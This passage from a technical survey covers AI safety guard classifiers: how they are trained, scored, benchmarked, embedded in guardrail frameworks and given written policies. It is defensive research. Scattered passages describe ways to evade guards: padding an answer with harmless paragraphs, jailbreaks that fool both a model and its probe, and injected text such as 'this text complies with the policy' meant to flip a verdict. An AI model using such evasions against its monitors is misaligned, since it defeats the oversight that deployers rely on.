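| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The figures are F1 scores out of 100. OpenAI's near-zero results probably reflect gaps in the 2022 taxonomy, which has no category for fraud or bad professional advice, more than a lack of expertise. ExpGuard also benefited from training on labels from the same three models that labelled the test. Even so, its specialist training data clearly helped with prompts. Without that data, F1 fell to 85.3 on prompts but only to 92.0 on answers, perhaps because a full answer makes the harm easier to recognize.

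Only some of the examples depend on expertise. One prompt asks how to give an enema using a fluid made for infusion into a vein, and a nurse would recognize the danger. Another asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. Choi and colleagues label it harmful, while noting that lawyers routinely try to select favourable jurors. Two experienced lawyers could both understand this request and still disagree about the label.

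*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach a reliable consensus on whether chatbots' answers were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to different clinical frameworks and norms. Hiring specialists is a good way to catch harms that others miss, but the specialists may disagree with each other.

### Four ways to record a split vote

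Suppose ten labellers judge the fasting plan, and six say "unsafe" while four say "safe". Five of the ten are under 30, and four of those five say "unsafe", compared with two of the five older labellers. The developer can record this result in several ways, and the guard learns something different from each.

| Record | Training label | What the guard learns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unsafe | A score near 1, as if all ten had agreed |
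| Full distribution | 60% unsafe | A score near 0.6 |
| One label per group | Unsafe for the younger group, safe for the older | Two separate verdicts |
| Third class | Controversial | That the verdict depends on the deployer |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. If q is the share of "unsafe" votes and s is the guard's score, the standard loss for this text is

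−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = q. A majority vote replaces q = 0.6 with q = 1, so training pushes the score towards 1. Using the ten votes as ten separate examples has the same effect as using the distribution, because the ten losses average out to the formula above. The score of 0.6 then estimates the share of labellers who would object, which isn't the same as a 60% chance that the text breaks the policy.

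A majority vote discards the four dissenters' labels, which helps if they made mistakes but hurts if one of them was the only doctor on the panel. The result is also unstable with few labellers. Of the 120 ways to choose three of these ten people, 40 produce a majority for "safe", so a project with three labellers per item would have had a one-in-three chance of training the guard on the opposite label.

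The full distribution of votes preserves disagreement, but it also preserves labelling mistakes and needs many votes per item to be accurate. One label per group makes sense when a deployer serves the groups separately, for example with different policies for different countries. But here, the older group's label would flip if a single labeller in it changed their mind, and the evidence on individual labellers suggests that many group labels would be fragile.

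Some developers drop contested items. Choi and colleagues discarded 4.8% of their generated specialist examples because no two of the three models chose the same harm category. Dropping contested items makes the training data cleaner, but the guard then trains on less borderline text and the test becomes easier than real traffic.

#### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third class, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a strict mode, which treats this class as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe, so an operator can use one guard for two policies. The table compares F1 for the 4-billion-parameter version with F1 for the same guard trained on two classes.

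| Prompt benchmark | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

Loose mode gains about 10 points on the two benchmarks with permissive labels and loses about 11 on Aegis, whose labels are stricter. Much of the two-class guard's apparent error was therefore a mismatch between its strictness and that of the labels.

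The headline averages overstate the guard's performance because the Qwen Team uses the better mode for each benchmark. The largest version averages 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks this way, but about 86 in either mode alone, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard. Choosing the mode is fair if an operator knows in advance how strict their policy is.

The Qwen Team labelled a text "controversial" when its strict and loose models disagreed about it, not when people did. It trained the two models by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, though its report contradicts itself on which ratio produced which model. A text that splits ten people six to four gets the label only if the models also disagree about it, and a text that people agree on can get the label if it confuses the models.

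### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Benchmarks, like training data, rely on labellers, whose mistakes limit what any score can mean. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard that checks prompts. Its developers reviewed the guard's remaining failures on seven benchmarks and concluded that most of the prompts labelled harmful that it had missed were mislabelled.

They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and their method was biased towards it. They reviewed only the guard's failures, so correcting labels could only raise its score. When the guard agreed with a wrong label, the item counted as a success and nobody reviewed it. A fair audit also has to review a sample of the successes.

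It can also be hard to say what counts as a wrong label. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models argue over whether an answer breaks a written policy. They list answers that they consider violations but that benchmarks label as safe. One recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, which they say breaks a rule against presenting false information as fact. If the benchmark's own policy had no such rule, the disagreement comes from a difference between policies, not a labelling mistake. In another, the model offers to write fake news but doesn't write any, and a vague rule wouldn't settle whether the offer counts as a violation.

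Relabelling gives some idea of how many labels are open to dispute. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 32,460 items from nine guard datasets under one list of 15 categories. The models agreed fully on 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327 (38%). The rate of wrong verdicts is probably much lower than 38%, because full agreement also required the models to match on every category. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' actions, reviewers checked every item and changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of harm.

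Even a few wrong labels matter when unsafe items are rare. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them truly unsafe, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. One unsafe item is then labelled "safe", and 19 safe items are labelled "unsafe". A perfect guard flags the 50 truly unsafe items, but only 49 of these are among the 68 labelled "unsafe", so its measured recall is 72% and its F1 is 0.83. With 500 unsafe items and the same error rate, its F1 would be 0.98.

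As a guard improves, label errors account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. Evidence for this comes from image recognition, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a sample of 598 difficult pictures. For each of the five most accurate models, between 31% and 37% of errors were on pictures that two judges considered mislabelled. Accepting the judges' corrections as well as the original labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

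A guard with an F1 above 0.83 on the benchmark with 50 unsafe items must have reproduced some of the labellers' mistakes, which is easiest for a guard trained on labels from the same people. Someone choosing between two guards with similar accuracy only needs to recheck the items on which their verdicts differ, because correcting any other label changes both guards' accuracy equally.

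## How text guards and guardrail frameworks work

A developer with labelled examples still has to choose what kind of model to train on them. Every text guard uses a neural network to turn the text into lists of numbers, then reduces those numbers to a score. Designs differ in how they calculate the score from the numbers, how much computation each verdict takes, and whether the network is part of the guard or the protected model.

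### One output head per category

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system started as a small GPT model, which predicts the next token of a text. The model computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and its last layer converts the hidden state into a raw number, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Markov and colleagues replaced that layer with eight small networks, or heads, one for each category the system scores. Each head reduces the hidden state to 256 intermediate values and then to a single logit.

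A logit can be any size, so the system has to convert it into a score between 0 and 1. The usual function for separate yes-or-no questions is the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns a logit of 0 into 0.5, a logit of 2 into 0.88 and a logit of −2 into 0.12. With a sigmoid for each head, the scores don't have to add up to 1, so a text can score 0.9 for both hate and violence.

Markov and colleagues found that separate heads worked better than one deeper network with eight outputs. The categories interfered less with each other, and there were fewer parameters to train. The heads still share the whole model beneath them, so training on one category can affect the others. The main drawback is that the categories are fixed. To add a ninth, a developer has to add a head and find labelled examples for it.

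### A language model that writes the verdict

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) keeps the language model's last layer and uses it to generate the verdict as text. The input is an instruction, a list of categories and the conversation. The output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. According to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), Meta made the first version by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a taxonomy of six categories.

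The score comes from the logits of the two label tokens. Written out, the formula that Liu and colleagues use is

score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)).

If the logit is 3.1 for "unsafe" and 1.9 for "safe", the score is e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + e^1.9), which is about 22.2 / (22.2 + 6.7), or 0.77. Logits of 11.2 and 10.0 would give the same score, because the formula is equivalent to the sigmoid of the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. With two labels, this design therefore ends in the same function as a separate head.

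The formula ignores every other token the model might have written. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 2%, "safe" 1% and everything else 97%, the score is 0.67, although the model was probably about to write something that isn't a verdict. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), whose labels are "Yes" and "No", has an optional correction that adds a constant α to each label's probability before dividing. With α = 0.05, the score of 0.67 falls to 0.54, while the score of a guard that gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 5% only falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Google set α to zero for its published results, so they don't show whether the correction helps.

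An operator needs the logits to calculate any of this. If a hosted guard returns only the word "unsafe", the operator has no score and therefore no threshold to adjust.

#### From Llama Guard to Nemotron

Most later guards keep this basic design and change what the model has to answer.

| Guard | Developer | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (2024) | Allen Institute for AI | Separate verdicts on the request, the answer, and whether the answer is a refusal |
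| ShieldGemma (2024) | Google | One yes-or-no question per category, in three model sizes |
| Granite Guardian (2024) | IBM | Also checks whether retrieved documents support an answer |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Meta | A larger model (12 billion parameters) that also takes images |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Alibaba | A third label, and a version that classifies each token as it arrives |
| Nemotron guards (2025–26) | NVIDIA | Longer category lists, and optional reasoning before the verdict |

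WildGuard judges whether a response is a refusal, which makes it easier to distinguish an answer that discusses a bomb from one that declines to explain how to build it. Its developers trained it on 92,000 examples, with a mix of plain requests, jailbreaks, refusals and compliant answers.

ShieldGemma scores each category separately and uses the highest score as its overall score. Each extra category therefore adds false alarms, as does each extra check of an answer.

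NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 has 23 categories, including the vague "Needs Caution", and rates the user's message and the answer separately. Developers can turn reasoning on or off in the newer Nemotron 3.5 guards, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. A guard that reasons writes out an argument before the verdict, which takes longer, and it isn't clear that the wait is worthwhile for ordinary moderation. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a 2-billion-parameter label-only guard averaged 77.31 on judging answers, against 76.56 and 77.14 for two 3-billion-parameter reasoning guards. The differences are small, and the label-only guard's own developers reported them. The reasoning guards were also slightly ahead on several of the smaller test sets.

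### Small encoders

A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An encoder computes each token's hidden state from the whole text at once. It doesn't generate text, which makes it poorly suited to conversation but fast at classification.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder guard with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of candidate labels, each preceded by a marker, followed by the text to classify. The encoder computes a hidden state for every position in a single pass, and a small network then converts each marker's hidden state into a logit for its label. When only one label can apply, as with "safe" and "unsafe", GLiGuard uses the same formula as a label-token guard. When several can apply, it applies a sigmoid to each logit separately. One pass can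 therefore cover the safety verdict, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

GLiGuard's final verdict is "unsafe" if the safety label is "unsafe" or any harm category is flagged. Compared with using the safety label alone, this rule raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The rule also makes the threshold harder to set, because an operator who requires a higher safety score before blocking will still get false alarms from the harm categories unless they adjust those too.

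Stepanov and Smechov's Opir is a family of similar encoders, the smallest of which starts from a model with only 32 million parameters. Its taxonomy has 996 labels, including some for harmless text on sensitive subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity. These labels are meant to stop the guard from treating every mention of a dangerous subject as a violation.

Some encoders don't need a GPU. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained one to imitate Llama Guard 3, and it processed each request in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary CPU, where guards with billions of parameters take seconds.

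### Probes on the protected model

A probe is a small classifier that takes the protected model's own hidden states as input. In its simplest form, its score is

σ(w · h + b),

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters to train. The protected model computes h anyway in order to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no cost. Zaratiana and colleagues cite ShieldHead (2025) as an example of a classifier attached to a chat model in this way.

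A probe also has access to information that isn't in the text, namely how the model processed it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks signs of harmful intent through a model's successive layers and compares this method with four guards that receive only the raw text, including Llama Guard 3, all used without further training. A classifier trained on data similar to the test data would have an advantage in such a comparison even if hidden states weren't useful, so a fair comparison would include a text guard trained on the same examples.

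A probe requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that use a model through an API don't have. The developer also has to retrain the probe whenever the model changes. And because a probe depends on the model it protects, a jailbreak that changes how the model represents a request might work against both the model and the probe.

### What judging an answer requires

A guard has to determine what the user wants when it judges a prompt, and whether the model supplied it when it judges an answer. *ShieldGemma* has a separate instruction for each task. The rule for prompts prohibits both harmful content and attempts to obtain it, while the rule for answers prohibits only generating harmful content and treats the prompt as context.

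In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Prompt and answer labels agreed on 50.46% of the prompt-answer pairs, about as often as they would by chance. Only 509 prompts got a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 got one from all seven, so a guard that judges only the prompt can't predict which model will comply.

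The gap is partly due to differing definitions. About 84% of the malicious prompts came from two datasets of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions and don't necessarily ask for anything harmful. The experiment still shows how much guards improve when they can see the model's answer. The table gives results on 6,998 test pairs, 3.56% of them harmful. Specificity, calculated here from the published precision and recall, is the share of safe pairs that the guard passes.

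| Guard | Input | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt only | 5.2% | 73.1% | 51% | 0.10 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt and answer | 17.4% | 44.6% | 92% | 0.25 |
| WildGuard | Prompt only | 6.0% | 83.9% | 51% | 0.11 |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 50.1% | 73.5% | 97% | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on this data | Prompt and answer | 74.9% | 87.6% | 99% | 0.81 |

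When given only the prompt, both original guards would have blocked about half of the safe exchanges. Adding the answer helped WildGuard far more than Llama Guard 3, whose recall fell sharply. The retrained version did best, but the same language model had labelled both its training data and the test data.

#### The blank-response test

Liu and colleagues tested whether guards meant to classify a model's answer actually do so. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every answer with a single space, and ran three versions of Llama Guard to classify the answer. A space can't break any policy, so the guards should have given it a probability near zero of being unsafe.

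| Guard | Average probability of "safe" after safe prompts | After unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

When the prompt was also a space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompt heavily influences these guards, which behave as if they were classifying the prompt even when asked to classify the answer.

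A blank answer is unusual input, though, and a guard that receives one may simply judge the prompt instead. Llama Guard 3 does take real answers into account. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, adding the answer cut its false positive rate from about 49% to 8%. The bias probably matters most for very short answers, such as a one-line refusal, and for guards that check an answer while the model is still writing it. An answer is almost blank after three words, so a guard with this bias would stop many refusals at the first check just because the user had asked for something harmful.

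Guards work better if they wait for the first part of an answer. When Mishra and colleagues gave their retrained guards only the first 30% of each answer, the guards reached roughly 85–95% of their AUPRC on full answers. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no answer to about 0.78 with 30% of it and 0.885 with all of it. But an attacker who knows when the checks happen could ask the model to begin with several harmless paragraphs.

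Guards also have to work on answers from different models. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60.0 on answers by Llama 2 to 91.2 on answers by Starling, another open model. They suspect that guards generalize poorly when their training answers come from a single model. Some of the variation may simply arise because F1 tends to be lower for a model that rarely gives harmful answers.

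### How current guards compare

Artificial Analysis published a comparison of guards in 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. The comparison reports F1, recall, specificity and delay separately, which is what an operator needs, but it covers only prompts. Where a guard's template had a slot for the answer, Artificial Analysis left it empty, so the results can't help anyone choose a guard for outputs. Artificial Analysis also wrote the policy for guards that take one as input, so their scores depend partly on the quality of that policy.

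Stepanov and Smechov tested 11 guards on both prompts and answers. The table shows seven of them, with their average macro F1 over 12 test sets and their median delay for a text of 1,024 tokens. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "unsafe" and the F1 for "safe".

| Guard | Design | Macro F1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Writes its verdict | 0.806 | 98 ms |
| Opir, largest version | Encoder | 0.805 | 26 ms |
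| PolyGuard-Qwen | Writes its verdict | 0.790 | 309 ms |
| WildGuard | Writes its verdict | 0.765 | 243 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Writes its verdict | 0.746 | 91 ms |
| GLiGuard | Encoder | 0.691 | 29 ms |
| Opir, smallest version | Encoder | 0.624 | 9 ms |

Opir's training data included parts of two datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, that also supplied four of the 12 test sets. Without those four, the largest Opir averages 0.758 and Nemotron 0.789. Opir still comes second among the guards in the table, so a good encoder seems able to compete with much larger models. But the near-tie at the top is partly due to the choice of tests.

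GLiGuard's developers ranked their guard much higher than Stepanov and Smechov did. In the developers' test on answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, GLiGuard had the highest F1 of seven guards, 84.5 against WildGuard's 64.2. In Stepanov and Smechov's test on a dataset of the same name, GLiGuard came last of 11 with 74.8, and WildGuard scored 92.0. The two teams must have prepared the data or run the guards differently. An operator would be unwise to choose a guard from either table without testing it on their own traffic.

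Published delays are also hard to compare. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 91 milliseconds in one test and 486 in the other at the same text length. Model size is a poor guide to delay. Zaratiana and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma was faster than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, because ShieldGemma writes one token and Qwen3Guard writes several. A short delay doesn't guarantee high capacity either. The largest Opir returned each verdict almost four times as fast as Nemotron but processed only 51 texts per second, compared with Nemotron's 62.

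### What a guardrail framework adds

A guard only returns a score or a verdict. Other software controls when the guard runs, what text it receives and what happens with the result. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for this. Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to program guardrails and manage dialogue.

Suppose a bank uses it for a customer service chatbot. NeMo Guardrails calls each check a rail, and the bank can place rails at several points of a conversation:

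- Input rails check the customer's message. They can block it or change it, for example by masking an account number.
- Dialogue rails decide what happens next, such as whether to call the language model or send a fixed reply.
- Retrieval rails check documents that the system has fetched to help with the answer, and can drop a passage before the model receives it.
- Output rails check the model's answer before the customer receives it.

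The bank can write its rules in Colang, a small language made for the toolkit. A developer gives a few examples of a kind of message, such as "Which shares should I buy?", and names it "asks for investment advice". A rule can then make the chatbot answer every such message with a referral to a human adviser. Rules can also include conditions, call other programs and specify several turns of a conversation in order. For example, a rule can make the chatbot ask for identification before it discusses a balance, which a guard cannot do by itself.

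But the rule about investment advice works only if the system recognizes a request for it. A customer might write, "My bonus came in, where would you put it?" The system has to decide whether this is close enough to the examples, typically by measuring text similarity or prompting a language model. That decision is a classification, so it can produce false positives and false negatives. A rule that blocks whatever Llama Guard flags also depends on a classifier's accuracy. If the guard misses 20% of unsafe answers, no rule for handling flagged answers will affect the ones it missed.

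A framework can call several guards to catch some of what each one misses, but some unsafe text may still pass all of them, and each guard adds false alarms. Rules that don't require judgement about meaning are more dependable. For example, a developer can block anything in the format of a card number, or never give the chatbot access to the payment system.

A framework can also make a good guard worse by sending it the wrong input, such as an answer without its question or only the last message of a long conversation.

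## Guards that read the policy when they run

To change what most guards count as unsafe, a deployer has to label new examples and retrain the guard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier built this way never receives the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the flagged texts have in common.

A fixed guard computes a verdict f(x) from a text x alone. A policy-adaptive guard also takes the deployer's written rules P and computes f(x, P), so its verdict on the same text can change when the rules do. Llama Guard's input already includes a list of categories, but a model doesn't necessarily use the rules in its prompt. If similar texts always had the same labels in training, the model could learn to predict those labels without using the list.

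### Three designs

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, and the text to classify in the user message. The model reasons in writing about which rules apply, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as 0 or 1, or a rule number with a short reason. The design comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Because the usual output is a label without a score, a developer who wants fewer false alarms has to rewrite the policy instead of raising a threshold.

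OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI made the larger one. These figures look low partly because one wrong verdict makes the whole item count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each policy, and 32.5% to 89.4%.

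The guard in *Shieldstral* is much smaller, with 3 billion parameters, and answers its yes-or-no question without writing an argument. It calculates a score from the logits for "yes" and "no", as Llama Guard does from its two labels, so an operator can set a separate threshold for each question. But a policy with 25 rules takes 25 questions, unless the operator merges them into broader questions and loses detail.

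Shieldstral's developers trained it on about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model, and 4.5 million with images. They paired the same harmful text with different questions. For example, a message proposing to burn a place down while people sleep is labelled "yes" for encouraging physical violence but "no" for a neighbouring category. For the generated samples, the language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a neighbouring one. A guard that answered "yes" to anything dangerous would get one question in each pair wrong.

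The third design relies on variety in the definitions. Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on more than 384,000 examples and treated each category in each source's taxonomy as a separate task. They added written reasoning based on each source's definitions. They also shuffled the order in which the model gave its reasoning, label and category, so that it wouldn't depend on one output format.

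Their public benchmarks are a weak test of whether the guard can apply new definitions. Three of the dataset families, Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, also supplied training data. Public taxonomies also classify a lot of content the same way, so a guard could do well on an unfamiliar one even if it can't follow a rule that contradicts what it learned.

### One passage under two policies

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Mara pushed the knife in under his ribs and held him until he stopped moving." A story service for children and a crime-fiction service use the same guard with different rules:

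- **Children's service:** Flag any scene in which someone wounds or kills a person, including in fiction. Allow a plain statement that somebody has died.
- **Crime-fiction service:** Allow violence between characters, however graphic. Flag instructions that a reader could use to hurt someone, including in dialogue.

| Output | Children's service | Crime-fiction service |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's knife scene | Unsafe | Safe |
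| "Grandfather died in the spring," said the fox | Safe | Safe |
| A character explains how to make a poison, with quantities | Safe | Unsafe |

With gpt-oss-safeguard, each service would supply its whole policy. With Shieldstral, the children's service could ask, "Does this text describe someone wounding or killing a person?", and the crime-fiction service could ask whether the text gives instructions that a reader could use to hurt someone. Neither service would have to retrain the guard.

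The children's policy allows the poison recipe because the policy's author was thinking about frightening scenes and forgot about instructions. A guard that follows the policy exactly will allow the recipe too. A guard that relies on its training instead might catch the recipe, but it might also block Mara's scene for the crime writers.

### Do these guards follow the policy?

A good test of whether a guard follows its policy is to give it rules that conflict with its training. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from Ant Group and tests it on 2,000 items, half of them unsafe under the guard's default taxonomy and half safe. In each half, 500 items come with a policy containing a new rule that the item breaks, and the other 500 come with a policy containing only rules that don't apply to the item. Every policy leaves out any default rule that its item would break.

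The table shows how often two models flagged each group, calculated from the published accuracies. SingGuard ran in its slow mode, which reasons through the rules one by one. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model without guard training.

| Under the default taxonomy | Policy supplied | Correct verdict | SingGuard flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule applies | Unsafe | 75.8% | 52.4% |
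| Unsafe | No rule applies | Safe | 27.8% | 26.2% |
| Safe | A new rule applies | Unsafe | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Safe | No rule applies | Safe | 8.4% | 5.6% |

SingGuard's decisions depend on both the policy it is given and its own defaults. It flagged items about 48 percentage points more often when a rule in the policy applied to them than when none did. Whether or not a rule applied, it also flagged items that were unsafe by default about 19 points more often than other items. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average differences were about 29 and 18 points.

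Bai and colleagues trained SingGuard on items whose correct label changed when they edited a rule. The comparison suggests that guard training made the model much more responsive to the policy without reducing the influence of its defaults. Some of the 19-point gap may have another cause, because the groups contain different items and because language models wrote and checked the new rules.

For the crime-fiction service, Mara's scene belongs in the second row, where SingGuard wrongly flagged more than a quarter of items. Roblox's rule against soliciting tips resembles the third row, where SingGuard missed 43%. A policy-adaptive guard seems least reliable on unusual rules like these, which are the ones deployers most need it for.

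#### Narrow rules

A guard can also fail by applying a narrow rule too broadly. *Shieldstral* tests this with 90 fixed questions, using some texts that break the rule being tested and others that break a neighbouring rule instead. The Shieldstral model had an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, which received a policy for each category and reasoned at its highest setting. The test used different categories and language models than training did, so memorized categories can't explain much of the result.

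A guard can get a high F1 here without distinguishing violations from other items. On the validation set that the developers used to compare versions of Shieldstral, "yes" was the right answer for about 62% of items, so always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of about 77%. The version trained only on public data scored 61.1%, because it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated pairs raised F1 to 84.4% and recall to 95.0%, but the published figures imply that this version also wrongly flagged about half of the items whose right answer was "no".

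The developers then blended this version's weights with those of the public-data version and a general chat model. False alarms fell to about 13% of the "no" items, but recall also fell, to 85.7%. Training on the generated pairs had taught the guard to find violations of unfamiliar rules, but it regained most of its ability to ignore violations of neighbouring rules only after the blending.

#### Tests from other developers

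*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests several guards on two benchmarks for policy following. DynaBench uses user-defined policies, and PolicyGuardBench asks whether an AI agent's actions violate a given policy. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. PolicyGuard-4B is a different system from the PolicyGuard that checks coding agents for leaks.

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
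| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |

The policy-following guards PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard each did better on its own developers' benchmark. DynaGuard scored only 59.3 on PolicyGuard-4B's benchmark, where a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7 if half the cases were violations. Qwen3Guard came within about five points of DynaGuard on DynaBench, although its developers built it around fixed categories. Many of the violations in DynaBench may also be unsafe by ordinary standards. If so, a high score there is weak evidence that a guard follows the policy. Pham and colleagues also found that guards' confidence scores could be badly miscalibrated on these benchmarks, which makes those scores harder to use.

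### Costs of supplying the policy each time

SingGuard took 7.28 seconds per item in slow mode, where it reasons before giving a verdict, and 0.43 seconds when it gave a verdict directly, but reasoning raised its accuracy on the changed policies only from 71.95% to 74.15%. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the model's first verdict has low confidence, reached 73.83% in 0.67 seconds and looks like the better choice for most deployers.

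OpenAI similarly limits how much computing Safety Reasoner uses. On subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall select the content for it to examine. Even so, OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

Long policies are another problem. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says the model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens works best. For longer sets of policies, it recommends condensing each one to 300–600 tokens. At that length, 25 categories like Roblox's would take 7,500 to 15,000 tokens. The deployer could split them into separate calls, which multiplies the cost, or put them all in one prompt, which OpenAI says reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. Keeping policies short also conflicts with the usual remedy for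 a bad rule, which is to add definitions and exceptions.

Small changes in wording may matter too. In its guide, OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to specify which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and to include examples from both sides of the boundary, but it gives no measurements of how much any of this helps. Shieldstral's training varied the wording of questions, but its test used one fixed wording per category, so it can't show how much a verdict would change if a deployer rephrased the question.

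A guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to give the system message priority over the user message, then tested whether a user could make it say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The smaller model resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the general model it came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the figures don't measure how often an attacker could change a verdict. A deployer should test that directly, for example by adding "this text complies with the policy" to known violations.

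The model's written reasoning helps a reviewer see which rule the model applied, but it doesn't prove that the model applied the deployer's rules. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy, so reviewers need to compare the reasoning with the policy.

#### Labelled cases are still necessary

A policy-adaptive guard can work without a new training set, but the deployer still needs labelled cases to test it on each new policy. Suppose the children's service collects 100 outputs that break its rule and the guard catches 90 of them. The measured recall is 90%, but the true recall could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. To be reasonably confident that the guard's false positive rate is below 0.1%, the service would need to test about 3,000 safe outputs without a single false alarm.

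After editing a rule, the service has to rerun the whole test, because the new wording could affect the guard's verdict on any case. It only has to relabel the cases whose correct verdict might have changed.

A dedicated classifier may still be the better choice when there are enough labelled examples to train one. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A guard that reads the policy at run time makes most sense when a rule is new or changing, or has too few known violations to train on.

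### Who decides what is unsafe

A policy-adaptive guard lets the deployer define "unsafe", even for categories that the guard's developer didn't anticipate. The children's service and the crime-fiction service can use different taxonomies, and either can try a new rule the same day.

The rules can still be vague or incomplete. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide has four levels, SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4, and a rule to lower the severity by one when a case is unclear. An unclear SP2 case would become SP1, which doesn't exist. SP0 is allowed and SP2 isn't, so the policy doesn't settle whether to allow the case. A person might notice the gap and ask what to do, but a guard will usually produce a verdict anyway.

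A better policy also doesn't supply missing context. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but prohibits the same question with "to try the challenge" added. If the user mentioned the challenge ten messages earlier and the guard receives only the latest message, it will allow the question. The service also has to know that the user is a teenager before it can choose this policy.

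## Guards for images, audio, video and mixed content

When a chatbot accepts photographs or speech, a text guard covers only part of what goes in and out. A guard that handles images may have to do any of three tasks:

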